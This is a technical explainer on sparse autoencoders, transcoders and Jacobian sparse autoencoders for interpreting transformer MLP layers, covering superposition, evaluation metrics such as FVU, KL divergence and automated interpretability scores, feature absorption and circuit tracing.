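# Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and Jacobian sparse autoencoders for interpreting transformer MLPs

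## What a transformer MLP computes and why it is hard to read

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a long vector of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of blocks. A final step turns the vector into a prediction of the next token. Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer carries information between tokens, and then the multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, transforms each token's vector separately.

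Anyone who has the weights can compute what an MLP will output, but the intermediate values rarely correspond to anything a person has a name for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts, have found MLPs harder to explain than attention. Three of the field's tools learn a dictionary, a large set of units of which only a few are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one location in the model as a sum of a few learned directions. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. A Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, with an extra training term that favours few connections between the two.

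### The residual stream and the MLP

The vector that a token carries from block to block is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth it is simply the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one block does this:

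$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which also draw on earlier tokens. Researchers say that a sublayer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it adds a result. In the Pythia models, a family of small open models often used in interpretability experiments, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP's input is $x_{\text{pre}}$. Most transformers also rescale the stream just before the MLP reads it. Below, $x$ is whatever vector the MLP receives, and $y$ is the vector it adds to the stream.

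The standard MLP is

$$y = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors (biases), and $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest choice of $\varphi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smooth relative. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

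It helps to write the same equation neuron by neuron. Let $w_j$ be the $j$-th row of $W_1$ and $v_j$ the $j$-th column of $W_2$. Then

$$y = b_2 + \sum_j \varphi(w_j \cdot x + b_{1,j})\, v_j$$

Each neuron measures how far $x$ points along $w_j$ and, if the result is large enough, adds a multiple of $v_j$ to the residual stream. An MLP can therefore be seen as a long list of "if this, add that" rules. It would be the easiest part of a transformer to read if each $w_j$ and $v_j$ stood for something recognisable.

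Most recent models use a gated version, which adds a third matrix $P$:

$$y = W_2\big[\varphi(W_1 x) \odot (P x)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several choices of $\varphi$. The most widely used today is SwiGLU, where $\varphi(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. To keep the parameter count fixed, he cut the hidden layer to two thirds of its width (from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, for vectors of length 768). Log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the improvement. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, propose one based on an analysis of two-layer networks. They argue that gating makes training converge faster but has little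 effect on the gap between training and test error.

Gating makes a neuron harder to describe because the neuron reads its input along two directions instead of one. Its activation is roughly the product of the two readings, so the same neuron can add $v_j$ on one input and subtract it on another, depending on the sign of the second reading.

### A toy MLP

The following two-neuron MLP is an illustration made for this text and comes from no trained model:

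$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

It fits the standard form, with $W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$, $b_1 = (-1, 0)$, $W_2$ the identity matrix and $b_2 = 0$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first output is a rough AND, positive only when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The second output copies $x_1$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | Output $(y_1, y_2)$ |
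|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (0.3, 0.2) | −0.5 | (0, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.6) | −0.1 | (0, 0.3) |

The last two inputs produce identical outputs, although the third falls only 0.1 short of switching the first neuron on.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most real neurons, unlike those in the toy example, don't have a function that can be described in one sentence. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that is active on several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and we learn very little about the text from seeing it fire.

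The leading explanation is superposition. It rests on the idea that a model represents features (properties of the text, such as "this is a surname") as directions in its activation space, so that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

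Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in an $n$-dimensional space, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

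The pentagon arrangement works well only if features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read by taking a dot product with its direction. When one feature is active at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31, and the other two read about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads about 0.19, but the inactive feature between them reads about 0.62, the highest of the five.

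These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carried over to real models. Superposition is still the standard account, though. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses it as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, also give superposition as the reason MLP layers are difficult to interpret.

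*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that a model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single on-off neuron, and there are four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried training language models with activations so sparse that superposition could not arise, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This was a large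 part of why they turned to decomposing models after training.

The decomposition they looked for has the form

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ says how strongly that direction is present. They applied it to the MLP's neurons, but the same form works for the MLP's input or output. Two requirements follow from the superposition story. The dictionary should be overcomplete, with more directions than $x$ has dimensions, since there are more features than dimensions. And it should be sparse, with nearly all the $f_i(x)$ at zero on any given token. Sparsity is also what makes the problem solvable at all. In general a short vector does not determine a longer one, but it often does if the longer one is known to be mostly zeros, a fact that mathematicians study under the name of compressed sensing. *Sparse Autoencoders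 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the same link: features must be sparse for superposition to help a network, so a search for sparse combinations has a chance of recovering them.

The units of a learned dictionary are called latents. Many papers also call them features, using the same word for what the tool learned and what the model represents. Whether the two coincide is an empirical question. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

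### Four things one might want explained

An explanation of an MLP could be an answer to any of four questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- What is in $x$? In the toy at (1, 1), both inputs are present at full strength.
- What is in $y$? Both outputs are present, also at full strength.
- What does the layer do between them? It computes a rough AND and a copy.
- Which parts of $x$ determine which parts of $y$? The first output depends on both inputs, the second on $x_1$ only.

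A complete list of what is in $x$ and $y$ on one token doesn't answer the third or fourth question. For example, a layer that copies both numbers would also turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Answering the third question doesn't answer the fourth either, because the first output would depend on both inputs whether it was their AND, their OR or their sum.

SAEs address the first two questions, transcoders the third and JSAEs the fourth. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) see no meaningful way yet to compare transcoders and JSAEs quantitatively, because they think the third and fourth questions are too different.

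The fourth question has a natural mathematical form. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$, $\partial y_i / \partial x_j$, is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly and everything else stays put. For the toy MLP,

$$J(1,\,1) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(0.3,\,0.2) = J(0.3,\,0.6) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

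At (1, 1), raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.1, which is the first column. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises only $y_1$, which is the second. At the other two points the top row is zero, because the first neuron is off and a small enough nudge leaves it off. A larger one may not: from (0.3, 0.6), moving $x_2$ to 0.8 brings $y_1$ up to 0.1. For the standard MLP the general formula is

$$J(x) = W_2\,\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(W_1 x + b_1)\big)\,W_1$$

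where $\varphi'$ is the slope of $\varphi$ and "diag" places the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix. With ReLU each slope is 0 or 1, so the Jacobian depends only on which neurons are on. The input space falls into regions, one for each pattern of active neurons, and within a region the MLP is exactly linear.

Because $J$ changes from region to region, a derivative measured on one token describes only how the MLP behaves near that token. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames in the MLP's input was important for activating some feature in its output. This derivative doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the output feature, or whether the output feature stays off in some sentences that contain a Polish surname. Averaging over many sentences obscures what happened in any particular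 one.

In real models, the coordinates of $x$ and $y$ also have no particular meaning. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and have the same model with different coordinates. A Jacobian between raw coordinates is therefore of little use to a human reader. Farnik and colleagues instead use the Jacobian between the latents of an input dictionary and those of an output dictionary.

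### How researchers score these tools

Each tool replaces the real activations with something simpler, so researchers need to measure how much the replacement loses and whether a person can understand the latents. The same few measures recur throughout the literature.

Sparsity is measured by $L_0$, the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token, and the other scores mean little without it. Many tools use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so $L_0$ equals $k$. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128. Having more active latents makes it easier to match the activations, but leaves more latents to read on every token.

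The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how closely the tool's output $\hat{x}$ matches its target. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

An FVU of zero means a perfect match. For a transcoder, the target is the MLP's output, so $y$ replaces $x$. FVU treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not the rest of the model is sensitive to them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, therefore uses it only as a secondary measure.

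The primary measure there is the loss increase, which is how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises on the same ordinary text when the tool's output replaces the real activations. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The increase depends heavily on where the tool is patched in. In *Gemma Scope*, it was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on MLP outputs, which is unsurprising because the stream carries everything and the MLP contributes one term.

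Some papers rescale the number. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports "loss recovered", which is

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{tool}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}$$

with $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activations. This can flatter a tool. If zeroing the site costs 2 units of loss, a tool that costs 0.1 scores 95%, and 0.1 may be a lot. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) has a striking case: an SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% by this kind of measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE patched in had the loss of a model trained on 10% of GPT-4's compute.

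The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole prediction before and after patching. If $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ from the original and the patched model, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal for every token. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose both models give 50% to the right token, but the original gives the other 50% to a sensible alternative while the patched model spreads it over nonsense. The loss is the same for both, but the KL divergence is large.

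Researchers rely on automated interpretability scores to measure readability. One language model, the explainer, is given snippets of text where a latent is active and writes a short explanation. A second, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. In simulation, the older method, the scorer predicts the strength of activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two methods that need less compute and have become common. In detection, the scorer is given a whole passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens.

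Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the" in legal documents, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". The explanation does well in fuzzing because the correct marks do fall on "the", but badly in detection because nearly every English passage contains the word. An explanation that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong token can still pass detection.

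Neither form tests how a latent affects the model's output. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE on Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its effect is easy to state, but no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active, and its detection score was a mediocre 0.6.

The scores may also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from several kinds of SAE on two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation. On both models and for every type of score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the kind of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable score overall,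 while fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording the explanation. Averages over many latents were much more stable than scores for individual latents. Mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another little or no more than expected by chance.

The experiment compared only SAEs, and transcoders might differ from SAEs more than SAEs differ from one another. Still, the result is a reason against comparing scores from different papers. A comparison is more trustworthy when one team runs both tools through the same pipeline and averages over hundreds of latents.

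## Single-site sparse autoencoders: what is represented at one location

An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation vector through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. To train one, researchers run an already trained language model over a large body of text, record the vector at one location for every token, and fit the SAE to those vectors.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

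Let $a$ be the recorded vector. It may be the MLP's input $x$, its output $y$ or an activation anywhere else in the model. Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (a - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ and $c_i$ are learned biases, and $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on this token. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind to minimise

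$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an $L_1$ penalty, adds up the latents' strengths. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE sparser but worsens the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the same two terms in the same year. Training usually fixes the length of each decoder vector at 1. Otherwise, it could halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

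The penalty has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is needed, and the true activation is $b + s\,d$. The loss is then $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. The latent is therefore too weak by $\lambda/2$, and a feature with strength below $\lambda/2$ doesn't appear at all.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* did away with the penalty. Its encoder uses the TopK rule instead, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone:

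$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors. With TopK, the researcher sets $L_0$ directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. TopK SAEs also reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary. Avoiding shrinkage is still a common reason for choosing TopK; *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study how models reason, gives this as its motive.

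Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions, in the pentagon arrangement described earlier, and a TopK SAE has found all five directions, with $e_i = d_i$ and $b = 0$. On the token "Paris", only feature 1, "capital city", is present, at strength 2. The activation is $a = 2d_1$, and its dot products with the five encoder vectors are 2, 0.62, −1.62, −1.62 and 0.62. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps the first and sets the others to zero. The decoder outputs $2d_1$, which equals $a$, and the only active latent is "capital city", at strength 2.

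A ReLU SAE does worse on this token. With encoder vectors of length 1.45 and biases of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 correctly gives 1 for latent 1 and 0 for its two neighbours. At strength 2, latent 1 is 2.45 instead of 2, and each neighbour is 0.45 instead of 0. The bias affects both whether the neighbours are silenced and how strong latent 1 is, and no single value gets both right at both strengths. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, note that TopK separates these two tasks better.

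An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly using the wrong latent. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both present at strength 1, their sum is 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The SAE with $k = 1$ activates latent 2 and makes no error, although feature 2 is absent. Such exact coincidences should be rare in a space with thousands of dimensions, but low reconstruction error still doesn't show that the latents match the features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation by having a latent for every direction, but it would be useless for interpretation.

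TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the text. JumpReLU, the main alternative today, gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. A latent keeps its value above the threshold and is set to zero below it, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The loss penalises the number of active latents, but this number doesn't change smoothly with the thresholds, so training uses an approximate gradient. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the other options at trading off sparsity against reconstruction. They added a penalty on latents that are active too often, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

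Large dictionaries also have a problem with dead latents, which stop activating during training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of latents died without any prevention. Two measures reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The encoder was initialized as the transpose of the decoder, and an extra loss term trained dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones.

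### Choosing the site

An SAE on the MLP's input $x$ shows which features are available to the layer. Many of them may be irrelevant to that layer, since $x$ is a rescaled copy of the residual stream and carries features that only later layers use. An SAE on the output $y$ shows what the layer adds to the residual stream at a given token.

Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the hidden layer, where it shows which combinations of neurons are active together. The map from the hidden layer to the output is linear, so a latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ always adds $z_i W_2 d_i$ to the output $y$. It is harder to tell what in the input $x$ activated those neurons, because the nonlinearity lies between $x$ and the hidden activations.

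Many projects, including *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), use the residual stream. An active latent there is evidence that the model represents something by this depth, but that representation could have come from any earlier layer, or from several. Projects must also choose the depth. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, on the reasoning that a layer near the end should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

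The site affects how much an SAE disturbs the model. McDougall and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, as in the first Gemma Scope. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on attention outputs disturbed the model most. McDougall and colleagues take the attention heads' outputs before the final matrix, while He, Wang and colleagues take them after it, which may explain some of the disagreement. The layer also mattered in Qwen3-1.7B. SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually better in later layers.

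He and colleagues also found that the number of active latents had little effect on the variance explained, but that the loss generally increased less when more latents were active. Judged only by variance explained, the sparser SAEs would have seemed just as good.

### The case for SAEs

An SAE needs only a vector for each token, so it can be trained anywhere in a model, including the residual stream, where there is no component whose input and output a transcoder could imitate. Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over SAEs on MLP outputs, but they list this flexibility as the SAE's one advantage. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the method to diffusion language models, which predict masked tokens, and trains separate TopK SAEs for masked and unmasked positions.

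The SAE's target is the model's own activation, so an experimenter can isolate the effect of one latent. With the SAE's error, $a - \hat{a}$, added back to its reconstruction, the model behaves exactly as before, and any change after switching off a latent is due to that latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses this method in its experiments.

The error is often large, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released SAEs on the same Wikipedia text. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 latents active, and 19% with 76.

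Steering is the most popular use of SAEs. To strengthen or suppress a property, the experimenter adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the activation,

$$a' = a + \alpha\, d_i$$

with $\alpha$ positive or negative. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, describes a case in which a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by strength on the bad response turned up one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. In another case, adding a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Each is a single example, which leaves open how often steering works.

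He et al. report success in steering Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. They looked for latents that were often and strongly active on the tokens of a sample refusal. But they count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a latent that merely makes the model apologise would also score well.

Latents can also serve as ready-made classifiers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. The latents clearly beat the raw coordinates of the residual stream, but this is a weak baseline because the coordinates have no particular meaning. An ordinary linear probe, a classifier that may use the whole activation vector, is a stronger baseline. When Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on whether a token starts with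 a given letter, no SAE matched the probe. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the probe was trained on labelled examples of the property and the SAE was not, but anyone who already knows what they are looking for and has the labels may not need an SAE.

SAEs also have the most published dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in the first Gemma Scope. *SLAM* (2026), a method that steers models along directions for linguistic structure, uses that collection, so it needed no SAE training of its own. The table compares three newer collections.

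| Collection | Models | Sites | Latents per SAE | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 in five sizes, 270M to 27B, before and after instruction tuning | Residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer | 16k and 262k; up to 1M on the residual stream at four layers | About 10 to 150 (JumpReLU) |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream at every layer | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 (TopK) |
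| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | The same three sites as Gemma Scope 2 at every layer; only the first residual-stream layers for 8B | 16k and 65k for the 1.7B model | 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model (JumpReLU) |

*Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of SAEs with one SAE per layer in each group, for a total of 544. None of the three collections includes SAEs on the MLP's input, so anyone who wants a matched pair of SAEs on an MLP's input and output must train at least the input SAE.

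Gemma Scope 2 also contains transcoders, which Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for tracing circuits, the chains of latents that lead to a particular output. For steering, or for finding latents connected to some behaviour, it recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active. According to the announcement, the team has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority but hopes the collection will be useful to others.

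### What an SAE leaves out

The toy MLP from the previous section, which computes a rough AND and a copy, shows why an SAE is a poor tool for circuits. An SAE on $y$ receives (0, 0.3) for both (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6), so it produces the same output for both, even though the second input was close to activating the first neuron. An SAE on the hidden layer has the same problem, because the ReLU has already removed the difference.

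An SAE trained on $x$ distinguishes the two inputs, but it would be the same SAE if the MLP computed an OR instead, because the SAE's training doesn't use the MLP's weights. The residual stream after the MLP contains $x + y$, which is (0.3, 0.5) for the first input and (0.3, 0.9) for the second. These vectors differ, but they don't show what the MLP added and what was already there.

Training SAEs on both $x$ and $y$ shows which latents tend to occur together, but these correlations can be misleading about what the MLP uses. If Polish surnames and Polish place names usually appear in the same documents, an output latent will correlate with both, even if the MLP uses only one of them.

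### Splitting and absorption

An SAE doesn't always divide things up the way a person would. A feature that has one latent in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where "starts with L" had become two latents, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy when a latent is added suggests that the latents share the feature. Splitting of this kind does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise.

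Feature absorption is more serious. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a dictionary has a general latent for "starts with the letter L" and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion", and someone who had seen it activate on "lemon", "ladder" and "lunch" would have no reason to expect this exception.

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Let $p$ be the unit vector for "starts with L" and $q$ a perpendicular unit vector for everything else about "lion". The activation on "lion" is $p + q$. Two separate latents can reconstruct it at strength 1 each, with a total $L_1$ penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with direction $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct it equally well at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. A TopK rule has no such penalty, but using one latent instead of two leaves one of the $k$ places free for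 another latent. Either way, training favours a "lion" latent that includes the letter information and a "starts with L" latent that does not activate on "lion".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

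Chanin and colleagues found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent in the Gemma Scope dictionary appears to detect tokens that start with S well, but it is off on the token "short", while a latent for variants of the word "short" is on. The "short" latent's decoder vector has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the letter information and that the SAE had included it in the "short" latent.

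"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably undercounts for two reasons. It registers a case only when the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the letter information to a different token. The evidence all comes from one spelling task, in which the general feature and the specific token always occur together. The results may differ for hierarchies where this relationship is less strict.

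An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent. This is a particular problem when a latent is used to detect deceptive or biased behaviour, where missed cases matter most. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction by itself and so encourages general latents to stay general. In its announcement, Google DeepMind claims only that this helps to reduce absorption.

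### Linking two SAEs

With one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, a researcher can ask how strongly each input latent affects each output latent. The direct method is activation patching, which means changing one activation, running the model again and measuring the difference. This takes a separate run for every latent, so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates the effect from derivatives. For an output latent $i$ that is active, with encoder vector $e_i$, and an input latent $j$ with decoder vector $d_j$,

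$$\frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j} = e_i \cdot J(x)\, d_j$$

where $J(x)$ is the MLP's Jacobian from the previous section. The formula follows the change through each stage. A small increase in latent $j$ moves the MLP's input along $d_j$, the Jacobian converts that into a movement of the output, and the encoder vector measures how much of the movement latent $i$ picks up. Multiplying by the current strength of latent $j$ gives an estimate of how far latent $i$ would fall if latent $j$ were switched off.

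The estimate can be badly wrong where the MLP is nonlinear. In the toy example, suppose the latents are the coordinates and the input is (0.8, 0.6), where $y_1 = 0.4$. The derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is 1, so attribution predicts that removing $x_1$ will lower $y_1$ by 0.8. But $y_1$ falls by only 0.4, because it stops at zero.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits whose nodes are SAE latents. Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are often polysemantic, so even a correct circuit could be hard to understand. Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to help a classifier generalise better. A person inspected the latents behind its decisions and removed those irrelevant to the task. An automated version of the method produced thousands of circuits for behaviours it had discovered without human help.

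These circuits are sparse because the method selects the latents that matter for one behaviour. The MLP may still connect each output latent to many input latents. Each SAE's loss depends only on its own reconstruction and number of active latents, not on the derivative above. A link vanishes only if $J(x)\,d_j$ is perpendicular to $e_i$, and nothing in the training encourages this. With 32 latents active on each side, a single token can have 1,024 links. Farnik and colleagues describe the graph between two ordinary SAEs as dense for this reason, and their Jacobian SAEs add a term for the derivative to the loss.

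## Transcoders: what the MLP reads and what it writes

A transcoder predicts the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$, so it can replace the MLP. A researcher can then trace an effect through the layer from latent to latent without computing the MLP's derivative, which is needed to link two SAEs.

### Architecture and training

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has an encoder and a decoder like those of a ReLU SAE:

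$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

They trained it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A transcoder has the same penalty and the same kind of error term as an SAE on the MLP's output. The only difference between their objectives is that the transcoder computes its reconstruction of $y$ from $x$, while the SAE computes it from $y$ itself. An SAE latent therefore detects a direction in $y$ and helps to rebuild the same vector. A transcoder latent has its encoder vector in the MLP's input space and its decoder vector in the output space, so it can detect one feature in the input and add a different one to the output. For example, one latent in GPT-2 is active on years in a certain range and makes later years more likely as the next token.

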